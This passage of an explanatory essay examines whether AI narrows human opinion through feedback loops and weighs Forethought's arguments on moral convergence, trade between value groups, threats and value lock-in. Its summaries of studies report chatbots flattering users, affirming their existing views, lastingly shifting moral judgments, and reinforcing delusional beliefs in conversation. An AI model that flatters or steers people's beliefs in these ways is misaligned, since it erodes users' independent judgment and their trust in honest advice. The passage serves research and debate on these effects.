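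Finally, they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences such as language and how long each person had used the site. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced the variety of what a given person wrote about, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity dropped. The new versions may have been better at certain tasks and so attracted more messages about them. The study also assumes that OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations broadly like these, which outsiders can't check. And it measures what people wrote about rather than what they believed, and someone can stop asking a chatbot about religion without losing their faith. The study therefore gives a reason to look for the loop but doesn't establish that it exists.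 Qiu and colleagues want AI companies to run randomized experiments, which could settle the question.

### Does AI advice narrow the range of opinion?

Newer experiments test one half of the loop, the influence of AI on people, and their results point in different directions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. Talking to the chatbot drew people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and the effect was about the same for moral and non-moral tasks. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart, because it tended to flatter users and support their first inclination. A more flattering version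 had a weaker effect. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. Accuracy did improve on tasks with a correct answer, so a narrower range of choices can be a sign that people have learned something.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no such narrowing in politics. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, most about policy proposals and a control group about travel. The spread of opinions on the proposals grew by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the difference from the control group could have been chance. In earlier organized debates, where people discussed the same proposals with one another, the spread had shrunk. The six models, each from a different company, had very similar effects on what people believed, which is a small piece of evidence that having more companies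 doesn't mean having more kinds of influence.

The effect may depend on how people use AI. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled extreme views in simulated groups toward the middle. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that AI pushes political views apart online, because people who ask it for help with a reply tend to get text that affirms their own side.

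In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots instructed to argue for particular moral judgments changed people's judgments, and the change lasted at least 14 days. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied chat logs from people with delusional beliefs. A model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. That is a feedback loop, but it ran within conversations between a chatbot and an unusual group of people. None of these studies followed the whole loop, in which people's opinions shape a new AI model through training and that model then influences people.

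### Would everyone agree in the end?

If everyone would reach the same moral conclusions after enough thought, the number of AIs would hardly matter, as long as someone kept thinking and acted on the result. Leibo and colleagues reject the hope that people would agree in this way, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt it even for people with superintelligent advisers.

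People with different values agree on a lot today, but mostly on things that help with almost any goal, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support building a hospital. With far better technology, the first might want to turn lives into uniform bliss, which the second could find nearly worthless.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more. If two people start at the same place and each walk 10 meters, they will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

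The walking comparison assumes that people set off in different directions. They would come to agree if the arguments for one view were much stronger than the rest, and superintelligent advisers could at least clear up disputes that rest on factual mistakes. Forethought accepts this, but points out that people may not want to follow the arguments. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that they would give the money to strangers after a million years of reflection, but still buy the present. Any moral truth may be strange enough that people ignore it, and if there is none, it's unclear what would bring everyone to the same view.

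### A bargain between two groups

Groups that never agree may still be able to trade. EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Greg could give to an anti-poverty charity if Paul became a vegetarian, and both would think the world had improved.

Forethought suggests that something similar could happen on a vast scale. Suppose there are 100 galaxies within reach. Traditionalists mainly want a good society in the Milky Way. Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and don't care where it is. Each group would give 100 points to a future in which it controlled everything, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

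| | Milky Way | The other 99 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditionalists** | 90 | 10 |
| **Utilitarians** | 1 | 99 |

If each group takes half of every galaxy and acts alone, each gets 50 points. If the traditionalists take the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest, the traditionalists get 90 and the utilitarians get 99.

Trade can help a small minority even more. Suppose the utilitarians control only a tenth of everything, which is worth 10 points to them and leaves the traditionalists with 90. They could trade their share of the Milky Way for enough of the other galaxies to hold half of them. The traditionalists would then have 95 points and the utilitarians 49.5. Under a dictator who cared only about the Milky Way, the utilitarians would have nothing to trade with. The possibility of such trades is one of Forethought's main reasons for wanting power to be widely spread.

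### How the bargain fails

Threats could wipe out these gains. In the example with equal groups, the traditionalists have 90 points after trading and the utilitarians have 99. The traditionalists could threaten to fill one planet with suffering, which the utilitarians would count as a loss of 60 points, unless the utilitarians handed over half of their galaxies. The utilitarians would have 39 points if they refused and 49.5 if they gave in, so they would probably give in. They would then have slightly less than before any trade, and the traditionalists would have 95. If the utilitarians refused and the traditionalists carried out the threat, there would be a great deal of suffering that neither group had wanted for its own sake.

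Forethought considers threats a serious danger, partly because groups with better values may be less willing to make them. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to create, then carrying out even a few threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. Forethought would give up a lot to prevent threats, but isn't sure that the groups would agree to a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would last.

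Trade also fails if the majority wants something worthless and can never get enough of it. Suppose the group with nine-tenths of the resources wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with monuments to itself. Each group values all galaxies equally, so no swap helps, and the utilitarians still get only 10 points. If they are right about what matters, the future is worth a tenth of what it could have been. They might do better if the monuments could also house happy minds, but Forethought doubts that such combinations will often work when each side wants one very specific thing.

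A majority could also ban what a minority values most. If the utilitarians needed digital minds to create happiness on a large scale, a universal ban on such minds would make their 99 galaxies nearly worthless to them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cared only about pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

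A bargain that accommodates different values could still lock in the values each side held when it signed. Forethought expects superintelligent AIs to make contracts that nobody can break, which would solve the problem of trust. But such a contract would still bind the utilitarians if they later decided that the Milky Way mattered after all.

### The cost of staying open

A society that can abandon bad values can also abandon good ones. In the book review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein points out that openness is itself a contested value and that future people may regret it. Forethought notes that refusing to lock in any values can look reckless, because a free society might later fall to fascism.

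Suppose an open society has a 1% chance per century of dropping a good rule if it has one, and a 10% chance per century of adopting the rule if it doesn't. In the long run, the society will have the rule about 91% of the time (10/11). A permanent rule is always in place, but it might be the wrong one. By this measure, people should make a rule permanent only if they are more than 91% sure it is right. Many people are that sure about a ban on slavery, but hardly anyone should be that sure about a complete theory of the good life.

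The calculation assumes that an open society can always recover. If a cruel ruler could make cruelty permanent during one bad century, the case for fixing some rules early would be stronger. MacAskill accepts a version of this argument. He says people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the lock-in paradox.

A ban on extreme cruelty is probably the strongest candidate. It would rule out very few futures that anyone could later have a good reason to want, so little would be lost if the ban turned out to be a mistake. It would also protect victims whom open debate might overlook. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, but Forethought observes that chickens can't protest or strike, and that people could design digital minds never to complain. Finally, the ban would forbid the most destructive threats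 in the bargain between the two groups.

The ban would be hard to keep small. Forethought warns that a few minimal norms could gradually lead to much wider lock-in. Somebody would have to decide whether "cruelty" covered factory farming, painful religious rites or deleting a digital mind, and each decision could become permanent too. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) also questions anyone's authority to legislate for humanity, and argues that preserving many values to avoid early lock-in isn't the same as accepting that people will always disagree deeply.

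A compromise would be to make the ban very hard to repeal instead of impossible. For instance, repeal might require three votes, held a century apart. If each vote had a 10% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a mistaken repeal would be 1 in 1,000. But the votes wouldn't be independent if the winners of the first could design the voters in the second, so the ban would also need a rule against designing voters.
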